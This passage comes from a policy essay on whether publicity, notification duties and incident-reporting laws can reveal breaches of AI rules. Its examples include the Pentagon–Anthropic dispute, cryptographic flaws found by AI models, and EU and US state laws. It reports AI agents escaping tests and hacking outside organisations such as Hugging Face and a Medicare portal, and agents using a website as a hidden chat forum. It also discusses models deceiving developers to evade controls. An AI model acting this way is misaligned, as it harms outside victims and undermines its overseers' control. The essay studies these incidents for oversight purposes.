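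When Anthropic refused to give way, defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk. The label is normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could use for spying or sabotage, and it discourages defence contractors from using the company's products. OpenAI reached its own agreement on classified use the same day and later published some of its wording.

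The public learned from the quarrel that the Pentagon would not accept these two limits in a contract, but did not learn of any instance of either practice. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the military used Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not confirm this, even though it was willing to fight the Pentagon in public.

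In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

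An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could alter or disable its software during a war. But a developer that keeps some control over its model is also more likely to notice a forbidden use and be able to stop it. If governments prefer suppliers without that control, fewer people outside the armed forces will be able to report a breach. The California ruling gives some protection to a company that speaks out, but it can't make the Pentagon willing to buy from that company.

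### Weaknesses in encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. A website publishes a number, its public key, which it computed from a secret number. Anyone who could work out the secret number from the public key could impersonate the website and, in some cases, read its traffic.

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks the same day to move faster to *post-quantum* encryption, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

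Three days later the companies gave their own account in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had "promptly" told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Without those dates, outsiders can't check how quickly the companies reported the weaknesses.

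Neither company treats cryptography itself as a secret subject. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks in detail. Companies seem to decide what to publish based on whether anyone could use it against a working system.

| Finding | Threat to systems in use | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, July 2026 | None | Description of the attack |
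| Attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher, July 2026 | None | Description of the attack |
| Anthropic's work on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, November 2026 | None, according to outside cryptographers | Research papers |
| Weaknesses reported to the government | Yes, but not immediate | That they exist |

The reasons for withholding a flaw in the mathematics of encryption are unusually strong. A company can often fix a software bug with an update, but a mathematical flaw means replacing the encryption method everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement in their own systems by several years and still expect it to continue into the first half of 2027. Until everyone has switched, a published attack would help criminals and spies more than defenders. Spies could also use it to decrypt messages they had already recorded, which no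 upgrade would protect.

Even a hint helps an attacker by showing where to look. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues that experts pieced together within days. The programmer Filippo Valsorda noticed which algorithms the NSA flagged in its guidance, and inferred that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people.

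The best attack previously known on a 256-bit curve takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. A cryptographer might call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took, for example, 2¹⁰⁰ steps. That would be about 270 million times faster, but a computer doing 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. So a curve can be "broken" even if nobody can read the messages it protects. It is unclear from the official statements how far the new attacks are from practical use.

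The NSA may have another reason to stay silent, because a flaw helps it spy only while its targets rely on the flawed method. Green and Long's theory predicts that states will conceal this kind of capability. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information could answer. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers the procedure biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke.

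### A pause that was itself secret

The public learned from leaks that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had made this request to OpenAI and Anthropic and had asked them to confine further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added Google to the list. Its anonymous sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

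*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials and companies had been discussing the problem since the summer. The companies had not cracked the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied with the request. Outsiders did not know about the request until December, so before then anyone outside who came across such research would have had no reason to report it.

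Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement. They endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. Sam Altman of OpenAI nevertheless said that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. The NSA is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant findings first.

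Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", since foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources noted that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

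Partial disclosure also had drawbacks. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement, and Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems down. But saying nothing would have given those organisations no reason to hurry. The companies told the government months before they told anyone else, which matters more to the question of how far a ban could rely on publicity. They faced no penalty for having found the flaws and did not need the prospect of public praise to report them.

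### Legal exemptions for national security

Secrecy about military AI does not depend only on classification. The laws that make other uses of AI more visible often leave it out.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The main legal reason is that EU countries have kept control of their own national security. The Act still covers a product that a company sells to both an army and hospitals. If the police start using a system built for soldiers, the Act applies to that use.

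By contrast, the Act requires high-risk AI systems used in law enforcement and border control to be registered in a section of an EU database that is closed to the public but open to the European Commission and national authorities. Police can therefore keep a system secret from the people they investigate while still disclosing it to some regulators.

The United States requires federal agencies to publish inventories of how they use AI. The 2020 executive order that introduced the inventories excluded classified uses and AI in defence and national security systems. The White House budget office's 2025 instructions exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The inventories can therefore show how the government uses AI to process benefit claims, for example, but not how it uses AI to choose targets. In October 2024, the Biden administration told national security agencies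 to keep lists of their high-impact uses and report them within the government.

Confidential oversight of this kind can be stricter than the public realises. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime", under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Such oversight works less well when the suspected violator is the government itself. A secret inventory helps to enforce a ban on military AI only if someone independent enough to object, such as a legislative committee or an inspector general, can read it.

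### Military AI on display

Governments advertise some of this technology. On 3 September 2025, China paraded uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and armed ground robots through Beijing before guests including the leaders of Russia and North Korea. A parade deters rivals better than the procurement notices that analysts have to search for in Chinese databases.

Militaries also disclose their AI work to get funding. In its budget request for 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomous systems their own category for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. Congress has to approve such spending, so officials have to explain at least some of what they want to buy. Israel's army has also promoted its methods. An Israeli official boasted in 2021 of having fought the first "AI war", and Human Rights Watch found that the army had written on its own website about the Gospel, a system for choosing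 buildings to bomb.

Such displays would do little to expose a breach of the limit Anthropic wanted, because that limit concerns who decides to fire. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement. A government that had removed it could keep showing off the drone's speed and range while assuring everyone that a soldier was still in charge.

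## Laws that require AI developers to notify

Civilian developers face more disclosure rules than armies do. A *notification duty* is a legal requirement to tell an authority that an AI model exists, has passed a threshold or has played a part in an incident. The European Union and California already impose such duties, and New York and Illinois will from the beginning of 2027. None of these laws bans frontier models, but they make a public boast more useful as evidence, because officials can check whether the company had told them about the model.

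### How the duty changes the choice to publicise

Suppose notifying costs a developer c, in paperwork and awkward questions, and failing to notify carries a fine F. A developer that announces a model without having notified is almost certain to pay F, so it does better to notify whenever c is less than F. A developer that keeps its model secret pays F only if someone finds out, which happens with probability q, so it notifies only if c is less than qF.

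Suppose notifying costs a company c = 1, the fine for failing to notify is F = 5, and the chance of catching a company that stays quiet is q = 0.1. A company that wants publicity will notify, because its own announcement would expose the failure and 1 is less than 5. A secretive company will not, because it saves 1 and risks an expected fine of 0.5. The fine would have to exceed 10 to change that. A notification duty therefore works best on developers who intend to go public anyway, though officials may hear from them much earlier than they would without it.

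### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act regulates *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with these capabilities counts as posing *systemic risk*, which brings stricter duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold.

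The company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). The deadline can therefore fall before training ends. The reason, according to the Act's preamble, is that companies plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*).

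A hypothetical company reserves chips for a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP lasting 100 days. At a steady pace, it uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP a day and reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on day 20. If the two-week notification period starts then, the company must notify by day 34. But it knew how large the run would be when it reserved the chips, so the period probably began before training did. The company notifies nobody, and on day 150 it announces the model's record test scores and offers the model to European customers.

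The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, finds no notice from the company. The announcement shows that the model exists but not how much computing power went into it, so the Office demands the training records. If they show 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the notice is at least 116 days late. If the company claims to have used only 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the presumption does not apply, but officials now have a figure they can check against its chips and electricity use. The Commission can fine the company separately for a misleading answer. It can also classify the model as a systemic risk without a notice.

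Because developers must notify, officials who see the announcement have a reason to ask for the figure and a date from which to measure the delay. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so rivals and journalists could notice if one were missing.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

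A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, fills in the details. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that signatories write a general safety framework, report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and send the AI Office a detailed report on each model they place on the market. The detailed report contains the test results, and companies do not have to submit one for a model they never put on the market.

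### Three American states

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents escape and break into other systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills that gap. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

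These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* gives the timetable as every three months or "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

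The section on incidents, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents, so an outside victim would not have to wait for the developer to do so.

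New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has provisions nearly identical to California's but shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours. Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to file a registration statement with its Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years, according to Kwon and Casper. Illinois's SB 315 also sets a 72-hour deadline and uses essentially the same definition of an incident, according to Fischer and Presta.

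| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model or developer exists | Each model expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Each large developer, every two years |
| Regular reports on internal use | None | Summaries, about every three months | Summaries, about every three months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
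| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The California and New York penalties are small for companies that spend billions on data centres. The risk of losing $1 million would not deter a developer that expected to gain a lot from a secret model, though the developer might worry more about the scandal.

The states also define an incident narrowly. California's definition covers stolen model weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Fischer and Presta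 conclude that no known escape has clearly met this standard.

### Telling officials without telling the public

Most of what developers report about internal use stays confidential. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and only officials who need the summaries may see them. From January 2027, the state must publish a yearly report on incidents, using only anonymised and combined information.

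If notifications are confidential, a company risks less by reporting a model, because the report doesn't alert competitors or give evidence to people who might sue. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has filed a report, or whether officials have ignored a warning.

Officials can also check a company's confidential statements against its public ones. If a company boasted about how much an internal model had helped its staff, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but its confidential summary for the same months described only light internal use, officials would have grounds to investigate. Journalists could not make this comparison because they would not have access to the summary.

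*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says SB 53 relies on companies to manage their risks and empowers government to verify what they say. Kwon and Casper are more critical, because companies submit summaries instead of the underlying test data, and neither California's law nor New York's sets up an independent way to check those summaries. The Carnegie report also calls for California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, so the disagreement is partly about what the law could become. For now, officials would struggle to catch a developer that filed a false summary and said nothing in public.

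Employees could help reveal breaches. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. An engineer who trained a forbidden model but had no responsibility for safety might not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

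When a developer reports to one authority, others may need the report too. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Each state would then not have to find out separately what a developer had told New York.

### Three gaps for in-house models

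Kwon and Casper examined the EU and California rules, New York's law and a federal bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and identified three gaps through which models used only inside a company can escape oversight.

One gap is *information asymmetry*. Internal models attract so little outside notice that officials may not know enough to establish that a developer falls under their rules. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. New York's register would list developers but not their internal models.

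Another gap is *static compliance*, meaning that the rules are designed for a finished product that changes only when the company issues a new version. But staff can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to report. Quarterly summaries limit how long this can continue, though they may not reveal how much has changed. The EU's Code relies on events, such as a model gaining access to new tools, instead of dates, but the company still judges whether the change matters.

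The remaining gap is uncertainty about which internal models the rules cover. California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on unapproved deployment would not apply to a purely internal model.

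Companies can exploit all three gaps, but information asymmetry is the most serious for a ban that relies on publicity, because legislators cannot make a company publicize a model it wants to hide. They can address the other two gaps by defining "extensively" and requiring more frequent reports.

### Does the EU Act cover models used only in-house?

Lawyers disagree about how far the EU AI Act covers a company's internal use of AI. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering such use and addresses the objections to them. Kwon and Casper draw on that analysis.

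The argument that the Act covers internal use starts from its distinction between a *model* and a *system*, such as a chatbot or coding agent built around a model. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, including for its "own use", but mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. However, its preamble says that when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as being on the market. A company that uses a model internally normally connects it to tools and company data, which makes it part of a system.

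The Commission also interprets developers' duties broadly. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties cover a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is exempt.

The law firm Weil takes the opposite view in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, which answers "Generally, no" to whether the Act covers a model used only internally. It relies on the same part of the preamble, which excludes internal use unless the model is essential to providing a product or service, or affects individuals' rights. The Commission's guidelines make the same two exceptions, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition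 of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Kwon and Casper reply that the research exclusion covers only what happens before a company starts using a system. A separate exemption applies to systems built solely for scientific research, but in their view a company that uses AI to develop commercial models faster does not qualify.

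Whether the Act covers a model may depend on what the model does. One that writes much of the code for a company's chatbot is arguably essential to a product, so the Act could cover it even on Weil's reading. One that designs experiments for a future model is less closely connected to anything the company sells. The prototype behind the July breach at Hugging Face is harder still to include, because OpenAI was mostly testing it. Location could also matter, because Kwon and Casper's argument concerns systems that a company uses in the EU. A developer that lets only its staff in California use a model therefore has another reason to say the Act doesn't apply.

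This uncertainty weakens the notification duty for models kept in-house, because the company can argue that it owed no notice. Authorities most need the duty in these cases, since there is no launch to expose a missing notice. A company that offers its model to Europeans clearly has to notify, and its launch would reveal a failure to do so.

### Filings and enforcement so far

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, its model evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 providers, according to a report that Soares cites. Mätzler writes that developers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions.

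In September, after several AI agents had escaped from tests, a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and that officials could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had volunteered documents, but *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) says the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests about security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission does not seem to have fined either company by early December.

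OpenAI has reported some incidents to the AI Office but not others. It reported the attack on Hugging Face, although Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a May incident involving RubyGems, an online store of software packages (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent researchers revealed that incident in September and said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, which OpenAI said it could not confirm. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

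Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which the law gives it some room to do. Fischer and Presta point out that even the Hugging Face attack caused no death or disruption of critical infrastructure, and did not clearly cause any of the other harms the Act lists. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack but that companies might not have to report future incidents.

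Less is known about California because its incident reports are confidential and the first public summary is not due until 2027. Developers may also have had little to file, since the law defines incidents narrowly.

Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents outside these regimes. OpenAI took a month to inform the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general enquiries inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. A law that set a fixed deadline and named an office to notify would have removed two of the excuses for delay, but only if it clearly covered the incident.

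### Reporting the use of AI to build AI

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that this would give Washington a closer look at such work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers.

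The proposal covers the kind of internal AI use that companies have least need to publicise. The summaries that state laws already require concern assessments of catastrophic risk, so a developer could comply without fully disclosing how much of its research AI does. Requiring developers to report this directly would leave less to their judgement and give officials specific information to compare with the companies' public claims about productivity.

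A law requiring developers to notify would still depend on honest reports. A limit on research done by AI would also need to define that research, since the same coding agent may fix both a billing page and a training program.

### Would firms simply say less?

If announcing a model can expose a missing notice, a company has a reason to stay silent. The effect should be small for a company that has notified, because it can still announce its model and collect the full benefit, but larger for one that has missed the deadline. Suppose that for such a company a public announcement is worth P = 10, private use of the model is worth K = 8, and the fine is 5. If it announces, it is certain to be fined, and if it stays silent, the chance of discovery is 0.1. Announcing yields 10 − 5 = 5 and silence yields 8 − 0.1 × 5 = 7.5, so the company stays silent. If private use were worth only 4, silence would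 yield 3.5 and the company would announce despite the fine.

Companies can also keep announcing models but leave out details that might trigger a duty. Many already withhold their training compute, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to do so. Weil advises American developers who want to stay outside the EU Act to write contracts that exclude use in the EU. This is a lawful example of firms adjusting what they write and sell to suit a rule's boundaries.

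There is little evidence yet that the new duties have made developers disclose less. In September, under pressure from the Commission and the press, OpenAI published further cases of misbehaving models and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. It may have done so because outsiders were already finding the incidents. A developer would not have that reason to disclose if a model's misbehavior left no trace outside the company.

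Legislators can reduce the problem by tying a duty to what a company does instead of what it announces or releases. The compute threshold in the EU AI Act works this way for models within the Act's scope, since a company must notify even if it announces nothing. Kwon and Casper suggest also counting the computing power a company uses to run a model. That would be harder to disguise than the model's purpose, but it might not track risk well.

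An authority could also fine companies less for notifying late than for not notifying at all. If the fine in the example fell to 1 for a company that notified late but before its announcement, the company would gain 9 by coming forward and 7.5 by staying silent. Medical journals that accepted late registration would create a similar incentive for researchers. But notifying late must not cost less than notifying on time. If notifying on time costs 1 and notifying late costs 1 plus a fine of 1, a company still does better to notify on time, unless it expects to gain more than the fine from the months of secrecy.

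## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A notification duty makes an announcement more useful to an authority, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to make one. Whether the responsible party has a reason depends on what it could gain from publicity, which varied widely between the cases.

The table also includes a case from arms control, Iraq, which hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its germ-weapons programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War. These came to light only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Several of the other acts in the table broke no binding rule.

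| Case | Who revealed it | What publicity offered the party responsible | Time hidden | Harm already done? | Could outsiders check? | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited babies, 2018 | A reporter, then He Jiankui | Scientific credit | 8 months from embryo transfer | Yes, two births | Possible, but no outsider has reported testing the twins | Three years in prison and a fine |
| Clonaid's baby, 2002 | Clonaid | Attention and new members | One day, by its own account | Probably no clone | No | None |
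| Hwang's faked stem cells, 2004–05 | A former colleague, journalists and anonymous scientists | Fame for the claim, ruin for the fraud | Almost two years | Yes, hundreds of eggs used | Yes | Lost post and suspended sentence |
| Tests by India and Pakistan (1998) and North Korea | Their governments | Deterrence and pride at home | Preparations only | Yes, the bombs existed | The blast, but not always the type of bomb | Sanctions, soon eased for India and Pakistan |
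| Israel's nuclear weapons | A technician, 1986 | Little, as rivals already believed in them | About two decades | Yes, weapons built | Partly, from photographs | None for Israel, 18 years in prison for the technician |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Its president, 1993 | Credit for disarming | More than ten years | Weapons already dismantled | Largely | None |
| Soviet germ weapons | Defectors, then Russia's president | Nothing | 17 years after the treaty took effect | Yes, more than 60 deaths | Yes, once scientists could visit | None |
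| Iraq's weapons programmes | A defector | Nothing | Several years | Yes, weapons built | Only through intrusive inspections | Sanctions and air strikes, then invasion |
| Boston University's hybrid virus, 2022 | The researchers | Publication | Until the preprint | None known | Yes | None |
| Fudan's self-replication tests, 2024 | The researchers | Credit and attention | Until the paper | None known | Yes | None |
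| Lavender, 2024 | Six intelligence officers | Little | Almost six months of war | Yes | Mostly not | None known |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Little | 3 days, and 8 before OpenAI's admission | Yes | Partly, through invited investigators | No known fine |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, 2026 | OpenAI | Credit and investors' interest | 3 days | None known | The proof, but not the model | None |

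Acts likely to bring credit or deterrence mostly became public within months, while several that were likely to bring neither stayed hidden for years. The table includes only cases that eventually came out, so it can't show how many breaches stay secret. Most of the harmful acts came to light too late to prevent the harm. Punishment depended more on who was responsible than on how dangerous the act was. The technician who exposed Israel's arsenal received a sentence six times as long as He Jiankui's.

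### When violators come forward

In the toy model, a violator announces a breach if P − S is positive and greater than K − qS. The cases add that the audience has to believe the claim. The conditions are therefore:

- The violator has an audience whose approval is worth more than the sanction, so P is greater than S.
- The feat is worth little in secret, so K is less than P − (1 − q)S.
- The violator can prove the feat. If b is the chance that the audience believes the claim, announcing pays only bP − S.

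Suppose P = 10, S = 4, K = 1 and q = 0.2. If everyone believes the violator (b = 1), announcing yields 6 and hiding yields 0.2. If b is 0.3, announcing yields −1, because the authority can punish a confession even if the violator's peers don't believe it. In that case, the violator does better to hide.

An authority also needs the violator's announcement to include what the violator would rather hide. He Jiankui's did, but Zilong Qiu's published research left out a patient's death.

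Some cases do not fit these conditions. Clonaid made its announcement without proof because it cared more about getting attention than being believed, and it had probably broken no rule it could be punished for. Israel didn't need to confess because other countries' suspicions gave it most of the deterrent value of its weapons. South Africa confessed after it had dismantled its weapons, and it publicised giving them up as the achievement. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack when others were close to finding out, and a violator may confess without expecting applause when q is near 1.

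### Five possible AI bans

A company that trained a model above a compute limit would gain by announcing the model but not the size of the training run. Outsiders would learn how well the model performed. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests testing models for capability gains that permitted work can't explain, but treats such gains only as a reason to investigate further. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers it sensible to monitor training compute itself for now, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, and can leave evidence before the model is finished.

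A ban on *releasing* a model with a dangerous capability is much better suited to publicity. A company can't sell a model to the general public in secret, so K is close to zero. The company might deny that the model is dangerous, but anyone with access could test it. If the company has published the weights, the authority will find out immediately but be unable to recall the copies. The release may also help others catch up. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a capability has appeared at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so steadily more people would find it worth acquiring.

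Someone who built a self-replicating system might or might not announce it, depending on their purpose. An academic would publish it for credit, and the paper would reveal both the act and the method. A criminal would have no reason to announce it, although victims might notice copies on their computers. A developer whose model unintentionally acquired the ability to self-replicate would gain little by disclosing it.

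Developers now talk freely about automating AI research in-house. Kwon and Casper quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the goal of a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", and the American think tank IFP describes similar statements from Anthropic's leaders. If a ban made such statements risky, companies could stop making them and still benefit from the work. Inspectors could use statements from before the ban mostly to decide where to look first. Public test results wouldn't help much either. According to IFP, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its Mythos models had made capabilities improve faster, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If outsiders can't tell whether openly automated research has sped up progress, they will struggle to infer secret automation from the resulting models.

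A government that used AI in a forbidden way in war might advertise the results while hiding the violation. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US military used Claude, through Palantir's Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign. Fifty officers working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each target, even though the overall rate of one every 86 seconds sounds too fast for careful human review. The figure therefore can't show whether the military broke a rule requiring human judgement, but an insider could, as the officers who described Lavender did.

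### Publicity beside other ways of finding breaches

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent "layers" for checking compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. The table compares these layers with public announcements.

| Method | Breaches it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | Those that bring credit or customers | The violator can stay silent |
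| Whistleblower programmes | Those that need many staff | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews with staff | Those that need many staff | Staff who lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Covert projects, including a state's own | Other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Security features built into AI chips | Forbidden work on known chips | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
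| Devices that read data passing between chips | Forbidden work on known chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure chips' activity, such as power use | Large undeclared work on known chips | Imprecise |

Baker and colleagues treat open-source information, such as news reports and social media posts, as a supplement to these layers. They note that checking a company's public products would miss anything it does not release. The economic or scientific effects of a forbidden model might appear only after the model had caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage, especially if the owner used it internally for AI research. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposed agreements into 34 categories, none of which is monitoring developers' public announcements.

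Scher's more recent catalogue of 28 mechanisms gives publicity a small role. Scher suggests that monitoring published research could catch "non-covert rulebreakers", such as researchers who break a ban for ideological reasons and post their findings online. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature for its nuclear inspections. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective means of detecting covert projects.

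Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a breach. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Some of them might report a breach, though signing a lawful letter is much less risky than doing so. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce the number of people a project needs, leaving fewer potential informants.

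### The case for a cheap first layer

An authority can monitor public announcements at little cost and without access to anyone's data centre. An announcement names the developer and often comes with evidence, so inspectors can save their time for developers that say less. Of the three kinds of violator that Scher considers, publicity suits established companies that mostly obey the law and academics with few resources, but not a covert state project.

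The need for publicity can deter violators even if none of them confesses. A company that has to hide a model can't sell it widely, cite it to raise money from the public or use it to recruit. If the model is worth 10 to the company in public and 4 in secret, the company loses 6 by hiding it, even if it is never sanctioned.

Scher describes a similar difficulty for secret research. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, an amount no known method could reliably detect. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale. A violator without a large hidden data centre would have to run the larger tests on monitored chips, where inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the training code.

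### Why a ban can remove the publicity it relies on

Because a stiffer sanction can silence violators without stopping them, it could also mislead an authority about whether its ban is working.

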